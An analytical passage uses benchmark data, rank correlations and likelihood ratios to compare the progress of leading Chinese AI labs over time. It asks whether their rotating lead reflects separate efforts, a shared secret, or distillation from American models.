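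Comparing ranks over a longer period requires two different indexes. In May 2025, Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025) put DeepSeek first with 68 points, followed by Alibaba with 62, Moonshot with an estimated 58, Z.ai with 56 and MiniMax with 40. Comparing that order with Epoch's for June 2026 gives a τ of 0.2. Most of the change came from DeepSeek's fall from first to fourth. Without DeepSeek, the order is nearly the same in both indexes, with five of the remaining six pairs in agreement and a τ of 0.67.

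Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders* (2025) describes the start of DeepSeek's fall in the rankings. DeepSeek had been making about one major release a month, but it slowed after May 2025, which let the other labs close the gap. A lab with a lasting secret could lose its lead by releasing less, but DeepSeek had published its main methods, so the other labs could use them.

### Gaps too small to rank

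In February 2026, all five labs were within 1.9 points of one another. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.5 runs from 145.5 to 154.7. If the errors in two models' scores were independent and roughly normal, the chance that Moonshot, in first place, was really ahead of Z.ai, in fifth, would be only about 69%.

Which lab was ahead even depends on the index. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that GLM-5 scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index that month, against 47 for Kimi K2.5. Z.ai was first among open-weight developers on that index but last of the five labs on the other.

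MiniMax's last place in June is also doubtful. Epoch had no score for MiniMax's newest model, M3, which tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index. Model size doesn't help settle close cases either. Willison notes that in August a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored one point less than GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion.

The ranks are therefore better evidence that no lab was far ahead than they are evidence of which lab was first on a given day. This still counts against one lab having a large secret.

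### When the models improved

The labs' largest gains on Epoch's index came at different times. DeepSeek gained 6.7 points from V3 to R1 in January 2025. Alibaba gained 6.2 points in April and another 5.3 in July, Moonshot gained 5.0 in November, and Z.ai gained 4.2 in April 2026. This timing fits separate efforts better than a secret that every lab learned in the same month.

But DeepSeek's gain, Alibaba's first gain and Moonshot's gain all came when each lab taught its main model to reason at length. The labs took this publicly known step at different times, so even staggered gains can have a common cause.

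The labs also improved together at times. Four of them released new flagship models in the three weeks before Chinese New Year in February 2026, perhaps because of the holiday. Between 31 March and 24 April, Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all reached new highs, with gains of 2.8, 3.0, 3.1 and 4.2 points. A shared source would produce such similar gains within a month, but we would also expect them from labs that read the same papers and hurry to answer one another's releases.

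Comparing skills also gives a mixed result. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi as the three leading open-weight models of April. Their scores were closest in the skills that all three labs compete on, at 34% to 36% on Humanity's Last Exam and 43% to 46% on a hard test of command-line work, well below GPT-5.5 on both. They differed much more on a test that rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones, where DeepSeek's model scored −10, Xiaomi's +4 and Moonshot's +6.

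### Do the gains follow American releases?

If the Chinese labs depended on American models, their gains should come at a regular interval after American releases. We can test this with Epoch's data by taking each of the ten models that set a new high among the five labs and counting the days since an American model last took the top spot on the index.

The ten Chinese models came out an average of 34 days after an American model last took the top spot. A new American model took the top about every seven weeks, so a day picked at random from the same period would fall about 31 days after such a release. With only ten models, chance alone would typically move the average by about a week, so the three-day difference is no evidence that Chinese gains follow American releases.

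This test would probably have missed a real dependence, though. A lab may need several months to collect another model's outputs, train on them and release the result, and two or three new American models can take the lead in that time. Nearly every Chinese release therefore comes at a plausible interval after some model whose outputs it could have been trained on. For instance, scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 came out 7 days after GPT-5.6 Sol and 49 days after Claude Opus 4.8, with Claude Fable 5 in between.

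scaling01 also looked for a moment when Chinese progress sped up, which might mark the start of large-scale distillation. On the Artificial Analysis index, the Chinese labs have improved faster than the American ones since some time between August and October 2025. But scaling01 has little confidence in this estimate. Catching up may be easier than leading, the labs may have trained for well-known tests, and the comparison includes only the two fastest-rising Chinese labs, Moonshot and Z.ai.

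The difference mostly disappears on Epoch's index, where scaling01's trend lines rise by 16.2 points a year for Z.ai and 13.8 for Moonshot, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic (18.1 without Mythos Preview).

Alibaba is a slightly better test case because the American agencies say its distillation began in late 2025. Its best score rose by 11.5 points between January and July 2025, by only 2.0 over the next seven months, and then by 6.2 between mid-February and mid-May 2026. The last rise fits the accusation, but Alibaba had improved almost as fast in early 2025, before the alleged campaign.

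The public data isn't enough to settle the question. Anthropic could learn more, because it knows when it closed the accounts it traced to each lab. If a lab's progress slowed some months after it lost access, while other labs kept their pace, that would be good evidence that the outputs of Anthropic's models had helped that lab.

### The labs that fell behind

A ranking of five successful labs leaves out the companies that fell behind. Those companies could also use DeepSeek's designs and the proxy services that sell access to Claude. The table gives the score of each company's best model in May 2025 on the Artificial Analysis index. The scores are estimates, based partly on the companies' own claims.

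| Company | Score, May 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 60 | Lost much of its pretraining team in 2024 and did not come close to the frontier again |
| StepFun | 55 | Began publishing weights after R1 and concentrated on models that also handle images and sound |
| Baichuan | 52 | Gave up general-purpose models for medical ones |
| 01.AI | 37 | Cut back its own large models and worked with Alibaba on a laboratory for industrial models |
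| Skywork | – | Stopped pretraining and began to fine-tune other companies' models |

In May 2025, few people could have picked the later winners from these scores. Baidu was slightly ahead of Moonshot and Z.ai, and Baichuan was well ahead of MiniMax, which had not yet released a reasoning model. Moonshot's best non-reasoning model had an estimated score of 30, the lowest among the seven start-ups that Artificial Analysis compared. Funding was not a clear guide either, since Baichuan had raised about $1 billion and MiniMax about $850 million.

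These cases show that access to common sources was not enough to succeed. StepFun is the most useful example, because the American agencies accuse it of the same distillation as the five labs, yet it never took the lead in any of these comparisons. Baichuan and 01.AI are weaker evidence. They cut back their general models before most of the distillation that Anthropic has described, so their decline doesn't show how much the outputs of American models could have helped them if they had kept developing their own.

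In mid-2025, Interconnects wasn't sure that Xiaomi was serious about pushing the frontier. By April 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro had tied with Kimi K2.6. The leader of the MiMo team had come from DeepSeek. A newcomer could hardly have risen so fast unless much of the necessary knowledge was available outside the leading labs.

### How much the rotation counts

Tuning models to well-known tests could alone cause some of the changes in rank, if the lab that tuned most recently comes first. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, suggests that a high rank may mean little on a less familiar task. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max scored 0%, GLM-5.3 scored 0.4% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 1.2%. The test is very hard for all models: the best, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 10.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.8%. Scores this close to zero can't rank the Chinese labs, but they give no sign that one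 of them has a large advantage the usual tests missed.

A likelihood ratio gives a rough measure of how strongly the changes in the lead count against one lab having a large secret. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab with such a secret would lead on 80% of dates and each of the other four labs on 5%. In the table of Epoch's scores, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot each lead on two of the six dates. That pattern is about 27 times as likely if all five labs have an equal chance of leading each time as it is if one lab has the secret. The true ratio is lower, because a lead often carries over from one date to the next and some labs had no scores in early 2025. The last four dates alone give a ratio of about 4.

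A source open to all five labs would give each an equal chance of leading, as would separate efforts, so the rotation in the lead is equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1). The rotation is fairly good evidence against a large secret held by one lab, but almost no evidence about whether all five learned from the same American models.
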